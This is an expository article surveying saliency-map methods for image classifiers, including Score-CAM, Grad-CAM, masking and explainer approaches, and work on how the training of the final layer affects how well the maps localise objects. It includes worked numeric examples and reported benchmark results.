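Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues sharpened them by enlarging each map and multiplying it by the result of guided backpropagation, which brings out details such as a tiger cat's stripes. However, guided backpropagation tends to bring out such details whichever class is being explained.

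### Weights from masking

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) objected in *Score-CAM* that a slope describes only tiny changes and can vanish when a network saturates. In one of their examples, the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when they showed the network only the region that map covered. Score-CAM therefore sets the weights by experiment. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales the map's values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by the result. The map's weight depends on how much higher the class score is for this masked photograph than for a reference image.

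Their formal definition uses these differences directly, but their algorithm passes them through a softmax across the feature maps, which makes every weight positive. The choice of scores also affects the map. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Wang and colleagues found that the "tiger cat" map covered both animals with scores from before a softmax, but only the cat with scores from after it.

The Score-CAM paper tested the maps by hiding half the pixels in each of 2,000 photographs, keeping the half that the map favoured, and measuring how far VGG-16's score for the class fell. The average fall was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The smaller fall is a good result for Score-CAM, although it has an advantage here because it chooses its weights with a similar test.

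Score-CAM is also slow, since a ResNet-50 needs 2,048 extra passes for a single map. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes several alternatives that also avoid gradients. Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and measures the change in the score. A later version saves time by grouping the maps. ReciproCAM masks positions in the feature maps instead of the image, and reportedly runs much faster than Score-CAM.

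### A horse and cart in four cells

Suppose a photograph shows a horse pulling a cart, and the network's last layer has just two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. One responds to hair and the other to wheels:

$$A^{\text{hair}} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both average 2. If the "horse" weights are 3 for hair and −1 for wheels, with no constant, the logit is 6 − 2 = 4. The class activation map is

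$$3A^{\text{hair}} - A^{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix}12 & 6\\ -4 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

which averages 4, as it should. If the "car" weights are −1 and 2, the same two feature maps give a "car" map with −4 and −2 in the top row and 8 and 6 in the bottom row.

For Grad-CAM, the slope of the "horse" logit is ¾ in every hair cell and −¼ in every wheel cell. The sum weighted by these slopes is 3 and 1.5 in the top row and −1 and 0.5 in the bottom row. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, and the other three values are CAM's divided by four.

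Score-CAM needs an assumption about how the network responds to masked photographs. Let's say that dimming part of the picture dims the cells there by the same factor, and that a black picture has a logit of 0. The hair mask is then 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0 and 0.5 in the bottom row. Through this mask the average hair value is 1.5 and the average wheel value 0.5, so the logit is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. Through the wheel mask, which shows only the bottom row, it is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The softmax turns 4 and −0.5 into weights of 0.989 and 0.011, and the map is

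$$\begin{pmatrix}3.96 & 1.98\\ 0.04 & 2.02\end{pmatrix}.$$

CAM scores the top right cell three times as high as the bottom right, where a wheel counts against "horse". Score-CAM scores these two cells about equally, and gives a slightly positive score to the bottom left cell, which lowers the logit. This happens because no feature map can count against the class if every weight is positive. The same is true in real networks, though they are less tidy than this example.

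### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM multiplies an entire feature map by one number. Suppose the layer after the hair map gives each cell in the top row a weight of 1 and each cell in the bottom row a weight of 0. The logit is then 4 + 2 = 6. The slopes average ½, so Grad-CAM gives 2 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The bottom right cell scores as high as the top right, although it has no effect on the logit.

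Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a realistic network with this property in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024; extended abstract at IJCAI 2025). They took a variant of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells, and permanently set to zero all the weights that lead from the bottom nine rows of cells to the next layer. Cells in the upper rows respond to overlapping parts of the photograph that extend some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, cannot affect the network's output. Trained on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeros.

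They then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the part the network can't see. For one set they joined pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and for the other they used an image generator. To measure how strongly each map lit up the unseen part, they took the square root of the summed squared scores there and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map has a ratio of 0. By my arithmetic, a map with the same score everywhere would have a ratio of 0.49.

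| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| HiResCAM | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM's 0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the map's squared scores. This is an error, since the correct value is zero, but most of the map is still in the part of the image that the network can use. Eigen-CAM, which finds the main pattern in the features without using the class, does slightly worse than a blank map.

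HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope instead of the average slope, so it gives the ignored cells zero. But in this network it blanks the bottom 61% of the picture, when only 24% of the picture cannot affect the logit. The other blanked pixels can affect it through the cells above them. Any method that enlarges a coarse grid has this problem, because a cell's position on the grid only roughly indicates which pixels affect it.

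Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a small untrained network with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive even in a part of the image the network can't see, unless that part is black. This is not very surprising, because with random weights the sum in each cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average has to be positive. The trained network is much better evidence that Grad-CAM can give positive scores to parts a network can't see.

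The criticism applies to networks whose later layers treat the cells of a feature map differently. When average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, as in ResNet-50, every cell of a map has the same slope, so a single weight per map is exact. Grad-CAM can still go wrong in such a network if the user applies it to an earlier layer.

### Hiding parts of the picture

The simplest masking method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013. A program covers part of the image, usually with a grey square, records how far the class score falls, and then moves the square and repeats. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 × 13 = 169 positions on a standard 224 × 224-pixel image, and each position needs a pass through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's maps looked very similar to occlusion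 maps and took far less computation.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, hides several regions at once. It divides the photograph into segments of similar colour, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments are visible, giving more weight to copies that keep most of the photograph. Each segment's score is its coefficient in that model.

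Fong and Vedaldi (2017) let an optimiser look for the best mask instead. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a general formula that covers this method and its successors:

$$\min_m\ \lambda_{\text{out}}\,L_{\text{out}}\big(F(x\odot(1-m))\big) + \lambda_{\text{in}}\,L_{\text{in}}\big(F(x\odot m)\big) + R(m).$$

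The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The term $L_{\text{out}}$ is low if the classifier $F$ fails to recognise the class when the marked pixels are removed, and $L_{\text{in}}$ is low if it recognises the class from the marked pixels alone. The last term, $R$, penalises large or ragged masks. Without it, marking the whole image would make both other terms low.

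These methods can disagree even if each works perfectly. Suppose the "horse" logit depends on two regions, the head and the body. In one network the logit is 4 if at least one region is visible, and in another it is 4 only if both are. Otherwise the logit is 0.

| Method | Either region is enough | Both regions are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | head 0, body 0 | head 4, body 4 |
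| LIME, all copies weighted equally | head 2, body 2 | head 2, body 2 |
| Smallest region whose removal destroys the score | head and body | head or body |
| Smallest region that preserves the score | head or body | head and body |

In the "head or body" network, where either region is enough, occlusion misses both because the visible region always makes up for the hidden one. LIME gives the same map for two networks that work in opposite ways. Giving more weight to nearly complete copies of the image would move its scores towards those of occlusion. The optimised masks do distinguish the networks, but for "head or body" the optimiser selects one region, perhaps arbitrarily, and the map doesn't show that either would have been enough.

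All these methods also have to replace the hidden pixels with something, so they depend on a reference image as much as integrated gradients does. Photographs of horses rarely contain grey squares, so when a grey square covers part of a horse, the square itself may cause part of the fall in the score.

### Explainer networks

Optimising a mask takes many passes through the classifier for each image. An explainer network avoids this because it is trained only once. In the formula above, Phang and colleagues replace $m$ with the output of a second network, $M(x;\theta)$, and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the total over many training images. Their explainer takes the internal activations of a ResNet-50 as input. With ten training images per class, its error at locating objects was only 0.7 points higher than after full training. In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), Stalder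 and colleagues train an explainer that returns a separate mask for each class in a single pass.

Neural networks are sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes, so a trained explainer, though fast, can learn to produce masks that exploit this weakness in one particular classifier. Such masks achieve their objective without marking anything a person would call evidence. Phang and colleagues therefore also tried training the explainer against a changing pool of classifiers, which they kept training on masked images. The error at locating objects fell from 35.7% to 33.4%, compared with 50.9% for a box around the entire image.

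However, they point out that an explainer trained against a fixed classifier searches for what that classifier uses, whereas one trained against a pool searches for anything that some classifier might use. The second may therefore be unsuitable for explaining a specific classifier. Locating the object more accurately is also no improvement if the classifier relies on the source tag.

Jethani and colleagues identified another risk: the explainer can encode the class in the mask. Suppose it recognises the class itself, then leaves only the top left corner visible for horses and only the bottom right corner for cars. Another network trained on these masked pictures can classify them by the position of the visible patch, even if the patch shows only sky. The masked pictures would then score very well, although the maps would be worthless as explanations.

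The danger is greatest when the explainer and the network that evaluates its masks are trained together, because the masks can become a code for the class. A frozen classifier that was never trained on masked images can't have learned such a code, but it may still respond to a patch of grass cut out in the shape of a horse. The pool of classifiers that Phang and colleagues used was trained on masked images, so it could in principle have this problem. Their low localisation error makes a code based on corners unlikely, but a code based on outlines remains possible.

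### What is enough to keep the prediction

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to optimising a mask for each photograph. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output $g$, such as the probability of "horse" or the backbone's list of features. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(T(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha.$$

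Here $\tilde{x}$ is the photograph with the pixels outside the mask replaced, $T$ is a random crop, rotation or change of colour, and $\alpha$ limits the average share of the photograph that the mask can keep. The replacement pixels blend a heavily blurred copy of the photograph with a twisted, recoloured and partly cut-away copy. The blurred copy preserves the rough layout, and the distorted copy makes it harder for the mask to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring.

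One test kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest scores and filled in the rest from their surroundings. A vision transformer then gave the correct class an average probability of 74% with SEAMS, 56% with the best competitor, 51% with integrated gradients and 14% with SmoothGrad. Like Score-CAM, SEAMS optimises something very close to what the test measures. The results for convolutional networks are less decisive. On photographs of premature babies' retinas, SEAMS beat SmoothGrad by 3 points in a test that deletes pixels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

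SEAMS took about 49 seconds per photograph in these comparisons, while integrated gradients took just over one. Using a tenth of the optimisation steps cut the time to 5 seconds and raised the 10% score from 73% to 80% on a sample of 100 photographs. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer optimisation makes the mask smaller, leaving too few ranked pixels to fill the 10%.

The masks depend strongly on the network. Masks for the class probability had a correlation of about 0.84 across different random starts of the optimisation on the same network, but only 0.27 between a transformer and a convolutional network. The two networks may well rely on different evidence, although each mask shows only one sufficient set of pixels among possibly many.

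This matters most when a photograph contains more evidence than the classifier needs. For a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark only one or a few of them, because these are enough to keep the prediction. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, which it is by their definition. But if either the horse or the source tag is enough for the classifier to predict "horse", the mask may mark only the horse, and an auditor who assumes the classifier doesn't use unmarked regions will miss the tag.

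### Feature maps at full resolution

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, combines CAM's weights with a much finer picture of each feature. To make each picture, the method sends one feature map's activations backwards through the frozen network to the pixels, as backpropagation does, while small trained steps correct the signal's brightness and contrast. Shu trains these steps so that the pictures from all the feature maps, weighted by how active each map was, add up to the original photograph.

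The result is a full-size picture $V_k$ for each feature map $k$. To explain a class $c$, Shu weights these pictures by the final layer's weights for that class, adds them to get $\sum_k w_{c,k}V_k$, and scores each pixel by its strength in the sum. This is CAM's formula with $V_k$ in place of the coarse grid $A^k$.

Each picture shows most of the scene, including the background, and so do the sum over the features with positive weights and the sum over those with negative weights. But when Shu adds these two sums, the background largely cancels and the object remains. His explanation is that every $V_k$ contains a multiple of the same scene plus a part of its own, and the positive and negative weights cancel the shared scene. The effect didn't appear in the vision transformer he tested.

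Shu compared the maps with three CAM methods on ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network. For both birds and pets, his method had the best deletion and insertion scores, which track the network's output as pixels are removed or restored in the order the map ranks them. It was not best on every localisation test. In the table, "overlap" is the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover, and "pointing" tests whether the map's highest score is on the object. Higher is better for both.

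| Method | Birds, overlap | Birds, pointing | Pets, overlap | Pets, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Score-CAM | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Adjoint inversion | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Shu suggests that the maps cover less of the object because they concentrate on small parts that matter for the decision, such as a bird's head. This fits the numbers, and a further experiment gives it some support. Using one photograph of a Birman cat, he ranked the feature maps by how much of each map's picture fell on the tail. He then removed 70% of them and measured the average probability of "Birman" on other photographs of the breed. The average was 0.61 when he removed the maps with the most tail first, 0.88 when he removed those with the least first, and 0.83 when he removed them at random.

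The training rewards pictures that look like the photograph, so sharp outlines in these maps may come from the photograph rather than from the decision, as they do in guided backpropagation. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have been a useful check.

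## Retraining the final layer to make maps class-specific

Almost every method so far starts from a logit, so its maps depend on the final layer's weights. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found that how those weights are trained can greatly affect the maps, though people usually apply saliency methods without considering it. They kept a network's backbone fixed and trained only the final layer with a different loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. The same saliency methods then often put far more of their positive score on the right object, while accuracy hardly changed.

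### One backbone, two final layers

Gairola and colleagues trained a backbone and froze its weights. They then trained two linear final layers, or probes, to classify ImageNet photographs from the frozen features. One was trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing one class among many, and the other with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They applied the same saliency method to each probe's logits, so any difference between the two sets of maps comes from the probes, which each have less than a tenth of the network's parameters.

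Most of the backbones were ResNet-50s. One learned from class labels. Three others (MoCov2, BYOL and DINO) learned without labels, by producing similar features for altered copies of the same photograph. The last, CLIP, learned to match pictures with their captions. Only the first has its own class scores, so the others need a probe to produce a logit to explain. Developers often add probes to such backbones, so the choice of probe matters in practice.

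### Grids and boxes

To score the maps, Gairola and colleagues mainly used the grid pointing game (GridPG). They arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid, gave the whole grid to the network, and made a map for each of the nine classes. The score is the share of a map's positive score that falls in the correct cell:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}.$$

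Here $A^+(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the cell that shows the class. A blank map gets 1/9, or 11.1%. The final figure is an average over 500 grids of photographs that the model being evaluated classifies correctly and most confidently.

The grid gives something close to a correct answer, because evidence for "goldfinch" should mostly be in the goldfinch's cell. But no training photograph looks like a grid of nine pictures. Two cells can also contain real evidence for the same class, for example if they show similar breeds of dog, and a faithful map would then lose points.

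The energy pointing game uses ordinary photographs and the same formula, with $R$ as the box that annotators drew around the object. A blank map's score is the fraction of the picture inside the box, so large objects produce high scores with any method. For one transformer, the average score was 71% over all boxes but 26% for boxes that covered less than a quarter of the picture.

### Why cross-entropy leaves the logits free to shift

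For a photograph whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log P_y = -S_y + \log \sum_k \exp S_k.$$

Adding the same number $\delta$ to every logit lowers the first term of the loss by $\delta$ and raises the second by $\delta$, so the loss stays the same. This number can differ from image to image. For example, adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class changes each logit from $S_c$ to $S_c + \Delta w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of features. Infinitely many probes therefore give the same probabilities and losses but different logits. A map of the logit includes the contribution of $\Delta w \cdot h$, even though this term is the same for every class and can't affect which class the probe predicts.

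Binary cross-entropy passes each logit through a sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adds up the losses for all the classes:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(S_y) - \sum_{c \neq y} \log\big(1 - \sigma(S_c)\big).$$

Raising every logit by the same amount no longer leaves the loss unchanged, because it lowers the loss for the correct class but increases it for the other 999 ImageNet classes.

Suppose a picture has two regions, the left with features (2, 0) and the right with features (0, 2), and each logit is the sum of the regions' contributions. The weights are (1, −1) for class A and (−1, 1) for class B. For class A, the left region contributes 2 and the right −2, so the left has 100% of the positive score. If we add (0, 3) to both weight vectors, they become (1, 2) and (−1, 4). The left region still contributes 2 to class A, but the right now contributes 4, so the left's share falls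 to 33%.

Cross-entropy doesn't penalize the second probe for its shifted logits. For an image that contains only the right region and has the label B, the original logits for A and B are −2 and 2, and the shifted ones are 4 and 8. The difference is 4 in both cases, so the cross-entropy stays at 0.018. The binary cross-entropy rises from about 0.25 to 4.02, almost entirely because the sigmoid turns A's new logit of 4 into a 98% probability, even though A isn't in the image.

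Gairola and colleagues built a pair of equivalent probes for a real network and used LRP to explain the class "bighorn". One probe scored 65.7% in the grid pointing game and the other 11.9%, about what a blank map gets on a grid of nine. The two probes have different logits, and LRP was explaining the logits, so this result differs from the similar-looking complaint by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP can give two explanations of the same function. The problem here comes from choosing to explain the logit, a large part of which has no bearing on the decision.

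The example shows that a shift can ruin a map, but not that ordinary training produces such a shift. Cross-entropy alone doesn't determine the shift, so the result depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. A penalty on large weights would determine the shift, because the smallest of the equivalent probes has weight vectors that add up to zero, like (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Gairola and colleagues used such a penalty only when they trained standard networks from end to end, so the shift in their probes remained undetermined. They hypothesise that the shift explains why cross-entropy maps are so diffuse.

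Binary cross-entropy doesn't remove all of the freedom either. If every training image contained exactly one of the two regions, we could add (3, 3) to both weight vectors and subtract 6 from both constants without changing any logit. The left region's share for class A would still fall to 67%. The total isn't fixed like this for real features, but it may vary little enough for the constants to absorb part of a shift. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (2025), which trained whole networks on small images, finds that the constants hardly affect the scores under cross-entropy but matter a good deal under binary cross-entropy.

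### How much the loss function changes the maps

With LRP and a ResNet-50, the grid scores rose for every kind of backbone:

| How the backbone learned | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 9% | 32% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Retraining the final layer had little effect on accuracy, which fell by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for the three backbones trained without labels and rose from 75.5% to 75.6% for the one trained with labels.

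Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the final layer is trained matters much more than how the backbone is trained. The table doesn't really support this. With binary cross-entropy, the scores range from 32% to 92% depending on the backbone, a wider gap than changing the loss ever produces.

Their conclusion fits better for B-cos networks, an architecture designed to be easier to interpret. An ordinary unit computes $w \cdot a$, the weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit multiplies this by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

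$$\lvert \cos(a, w) \rvert^{B-1}\, (w \cdot a).$$

With $B = 2$, the output is halved when the input is at 60 degrees to the weights, so training pushes the weights to line up with the patterns they detect. For any one image, the network is equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels, whose terms make up the saliency map. The grid scores of these maps rose from 15% to 87% for the backbone trained with labels, from 43% to 80% for DINO, from 48% to 81% for MoCov2 and from 43% to 71% for BYOL.

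Integrated gradients and LIME also improved on all the backbones. Score-CAM gained less on the ordinary ones, with 2 points for MoCov2 and BYOL and 12 for DINO. Grad-CAM and input times gradient improved consistently only on B-cos backbones. On the ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels, Grad-CAM rose from 16% to 42% and input times gradient from 10% to 18%, but neither improved reliably on the ordinary backbones trained without labels.

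For input times gradient, Gairola and colleagues blame the noisy gradients of ordinary networks, which is plausible. Grad-CAM is harder to explain. With a linear probe and average pooling, it uses the final layer's weights, so a shift in those weights directly changes the map. If that shift alone made the maps diffuse, Grad-CAM should have been one of the clearest successes. Gairola and colleagues point to earlier evidence that Grad-CAM can highlight backgrounds in networks trained without labels. That may well be true, but it means that the backbone's features also contribute to the diffuse maps.

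### Smaller gains on transformers and ordinary photographs

The results for vision transformers are similar but weaker. With CGW1, a method that passes relevance back through the layers where patches exchange information, the grid score rose from 34% to 50% for a transformer trained with labels. It rose from 31% to 43% for DINO and from 48% to 52% for MoCov3, a successor of MoCov2. Accuracy changed by −0.4, +0.4 and −1.2 points, respectively.

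The study also reports gains of up to 4.8 points for Rollout, which is odd. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others. Changing the probe doesn't change these matrices when the backbone is frozen, so the maps should be identical. Perhaps the software used a variant of Rollout that also depends on the class score.

In the energy pointing game, the gains for transformers almost disappear. CGW1's average over all boxes rose by 1.1 points for the transformer trained with labels, 0.2 for DINO and 0.4 for MoCov3, though it rose by about 2 points for the smallest boxes. The gains are probably small because an ordinary photograph often has one main object, and evidence shared by many classes also tends to fall on it. In a grid, the shared evidence can fall on eight other objects. The choice of loss therefore probably matters most for pictures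 that contain several of the classifier's classes, such as the horse and cart.

### Deeper probes

A linear probe can only add up features, and a backbone trained without labels may not have features that separate the classes this way. For example, if the backbone has one feature for "yellow" and another for "feathers", a linear probe for "goldfinch" that uses both will also score lemons higher because they are yellow. A probe with several layers can respond only when both features are present.

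Gairola and colleagues trained probes with two and three layers, using either B-cos units or ordinary ones. With three B-cos layers on ordinary ResNet-50 backbones, both accuracy and the grid score for integrated gradients went up:

| Backbone | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, three layers | Grid score, linear | Grid score, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
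| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

On a B-cos transformer trained with DINO, three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7% and the grid score from 80% to 83%.

Ordinary multi-layer probes also made the classifiers more accurate, but generally lowered their grid scores on ImageNet. On COCO, whose pictures show everyday scenes with several objects, their energy pointing scores rose. Gairola and colleagues attribute the difference to the B-cos units' pressure towards alignment. Whatever the cause, greater accuracy from the same features doesn't guarantee better-localised maps.

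### Is the better-localised map truer?

The shared part of the logits has no effect on which class wins, so a map without it is, in one respect, a better account of the decision. In the two-region example, the shifted probe's map makes the right region look like the main reason for choosing A, although that region favours B.

But a probe can get a high grid score even if training hasn't found the right shift. Suppose we subtract (0, 3) from the original weights instead of adding it. The weights become (1, −4) for A and (−1, −2) for B. The left region still has all of A's positive score. Class B now has no positive score anywhere, even though the right region is clearly evidence for it. The grid pointing game leaves out maps with no positive score, so this probe gets 100%. Binary cross-entropy could have a milder version of this effect. Every photograph is a negative example for 999 classes,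 which pushes most logits below zero and may give negative weights to any feature that many classes share. Positive scores would then remain only where the evidence is very specific to a class.

Pixel-deletion tests, which don't depend on where the object is, give weaker support. Gairola and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pixels first and checked how stable the prediction was. On B-cos backbones, the binary cross-entropy probes were mostly more stable, except with Grad-CAM. On ordinary backbones, only LRP benefited consistently, and results for the other methods were mixed. So integrated gradients and LIME localised objects better on these networks, but weren't clearly better at identifying pixels the classifier didn't need. The test also compares two different classifiers, and one may simply tolerate missing pixels better than the other.

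Neither pointing game would reveal a shortcut. The source tag is highly specific to horses, so binary cross-entropy training favors a probe that uses it, and a faithful map would lose points for highlighting the tag.

### Explaining the classifier one already has

A developer who can deploy the new probe can ignore the old one, because the maps explain the classifier in use. An auditor who must examine an existing classifier can't rely on the new probe's maps in the same way, because the retrained version has the same features but different weights and may make different decisions. Two classifiers with accuracies of 75.5% and 75.6% could in principle disagree on almost half of all pictures, if they never made a mistake on the same one. Probes on the same backbone will usually agree far more often than that, and an auditor can easily check how often they do. But even classifiers that give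 the same answers may do so for different reasons. The old horse classifier might depend on the tag while the new one depends mainly on the mane, in which case clean maps of the new one wouldn't reveal the problem with the old one.

Subtracting the average of all the classes' weight vectors from each one removes the shift without retraining and leaves every softmax probability unchanged. In the example, the average of (1, 2) and (−1, 4) is (0, 3), and subtracting it restores the original weights. The resulting map shows why a class scored above the average class. Comparing it with the map from a binary cross-entropy probe would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the shift.

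Another way is to explain one class against a particular alternative, by making a map of $S_A - S_B$. Its weights are (2, −2) both before and after the shift, so the shift cancels. Explaining the softmax probability does something similar for all the classes at once, because its gradient is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big).$$

The probabilities add up to one, so anything that every logit shares cancels. The resulting map compares class $c$ with the other classes, and the likeliest alternatives count most. If the network gives a photograph a very high probability of being a horse and a small probability of being a zebra, the map is close to one of "horse rather than zebra", and most of the animal's body may disappear from it. This is correct as a comparison of the two classes, but someone who wanted to know what the network used to detect a horse at all could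 easily misread it.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried gradients of the softmax outputs and didn't get good maps. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which re-examines a method for propagating such contrasts back to the pixels, describes the softmax version as valuable because it provably yields a weighted contrast. However, the review notes that all the results it examined measure success by the class probability. This measure favors maps derived from that probability over maps derived from the logit, so the results are weak evidence of which map is more faithful.

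Gupta and Arora instead make the classes compete for each pixel. Their method computes input times gradient or LRP scores for every class and sets a pixel to zero where the chosen class loses. With the shifted probe, the right region scores 4 for A and 8 for B, so the method sets that region to zero in A's map and the left region regains its 100% share. The method needs no retraining, and its maps respond as they should to scrambling the network's weights. But it discards information. A wheel that supports "car" strongly and "lorry" slightly more would vanish from the map for "car", although it may be a large part of why "car" scored higher than "horse".

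*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to a similar purpose, using gradients of a loss to weight the feature maps and leaving the photograph unchanged. The main advantage of all these methods over a new probe is that they explain the existing classifier. Unlike a deeper probe, they can't add class-specific features that the final layer has failed to pick out.

### Retraining more than the final layer

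Some researchers also change the backbone to make its gradients easier to read. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of skin lesions into three kinds, including melanoma. In adversarial training, the network learns from images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, which makes it less sensitive to such changes but usually less accurate. The ResNet-18's gradient maps were sharper than those of a normally trained network and mostly stayed within the lesion.

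Margeloiu and colleagues then froze the early layers of this robust network and trained the later ones in the ordinary way, with a low learning rate. Retraining the last three of its five groups of layers made the maps less noisy and raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, though accuracy remained below that of the standard network. The researchers suspect that the robust early layers make the maps clear, and that the later layers can combine their features in whatever way classifies best.

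This evidence is weak, because the maps were judged by eye and only on correctly classified pictures. Networks that differed only in the random order of the training images produced noticeably different maps. The maps also depended on the strength of the adversarial changes. In one example, the map highlighted hairs at a weak setting and the lesion at stronger ones. Stronger training may have stopped the network from using hairs, or it may have changed only the map.

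Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, train the whole network to be indifferent to the pixels that its own gradients rank lowest. At each step, their procedure replaces those pixels with random values to get a masked image $\tilde{x}$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(x)\,\Vert\,P(\tilde{x})\big).$$

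The second term measures how far the class probabilities for the masked image differ from those for the original. Keeping this difference small trains the network not to depend on pixels with small gradients, so its gradient map better shows which pixels it does not need. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training took about 155 minutes instead of 47 and used twice the memory.

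On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Ismail and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and found that accuracy fell faster after guided training than after ordinary training, whichever gradient-based method ranked the pixels. They ran this test only on MNIST because its black background is a natural replacement for deleted pixels. A faster fall can mean that the map, which describes the new network, is better at finding the pixels that network uses, or that the new network relies on fewer pixels and so loses accuracy more easily when they are removed.

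In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to rely on evidence inside object masks drawn by people. Every tenth training step, their method divides each picture into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the prediction when shown alone and weakens it when removed. If the most important region lies outside the object, the loss increases by the amount that region supports the prediction. Later regions outside the object also increase the loss, according to how much further support each one adds. The penalty applies only to pictures that the network already classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence.

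On Saliency-Bench, a set of everyday photographs with object masks, accuracy rose for all three networks they tried. But Chen and colleagues also tested two simpler ways of using the same masks, which sometimes blank out the background or swap it for another picture's:

| Network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Attribution constraint | Blanked backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 64.8% |
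| Vision transformer | 53.8% | 58.1% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 55.9% |

Most of the improvement here apparently comes from having the masks rather than from the saliency method. On a subset of ImageNet, the constraint had a clearer lead for the transformer and the ResNet, beating the better of the two alternatives by about 2.5 points, but it did worst of the three for CLIP.

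A network trained on its own saliency maps can reduce the penalty by no longer using the background, or by using it in a way that the saliency method doesn't detect. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the maps with methods not used in training. For the ResNet, the share of pictures in which Grad-CAM pointed at the object rose from 38% to 49%, and the score improved in five of the six combinations of network and method. This makes it less likely that the network merely learned to use the background in a way that one method misses, but Chen and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the network relies on the object.

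Such training might well stop the horse classifier from depending on the source tag, since the tag lies outside the horse. But an auditor who wants to know whether the original classifier used the tag still has to test the original.

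## Reading the whole classifier from a simpler final layer

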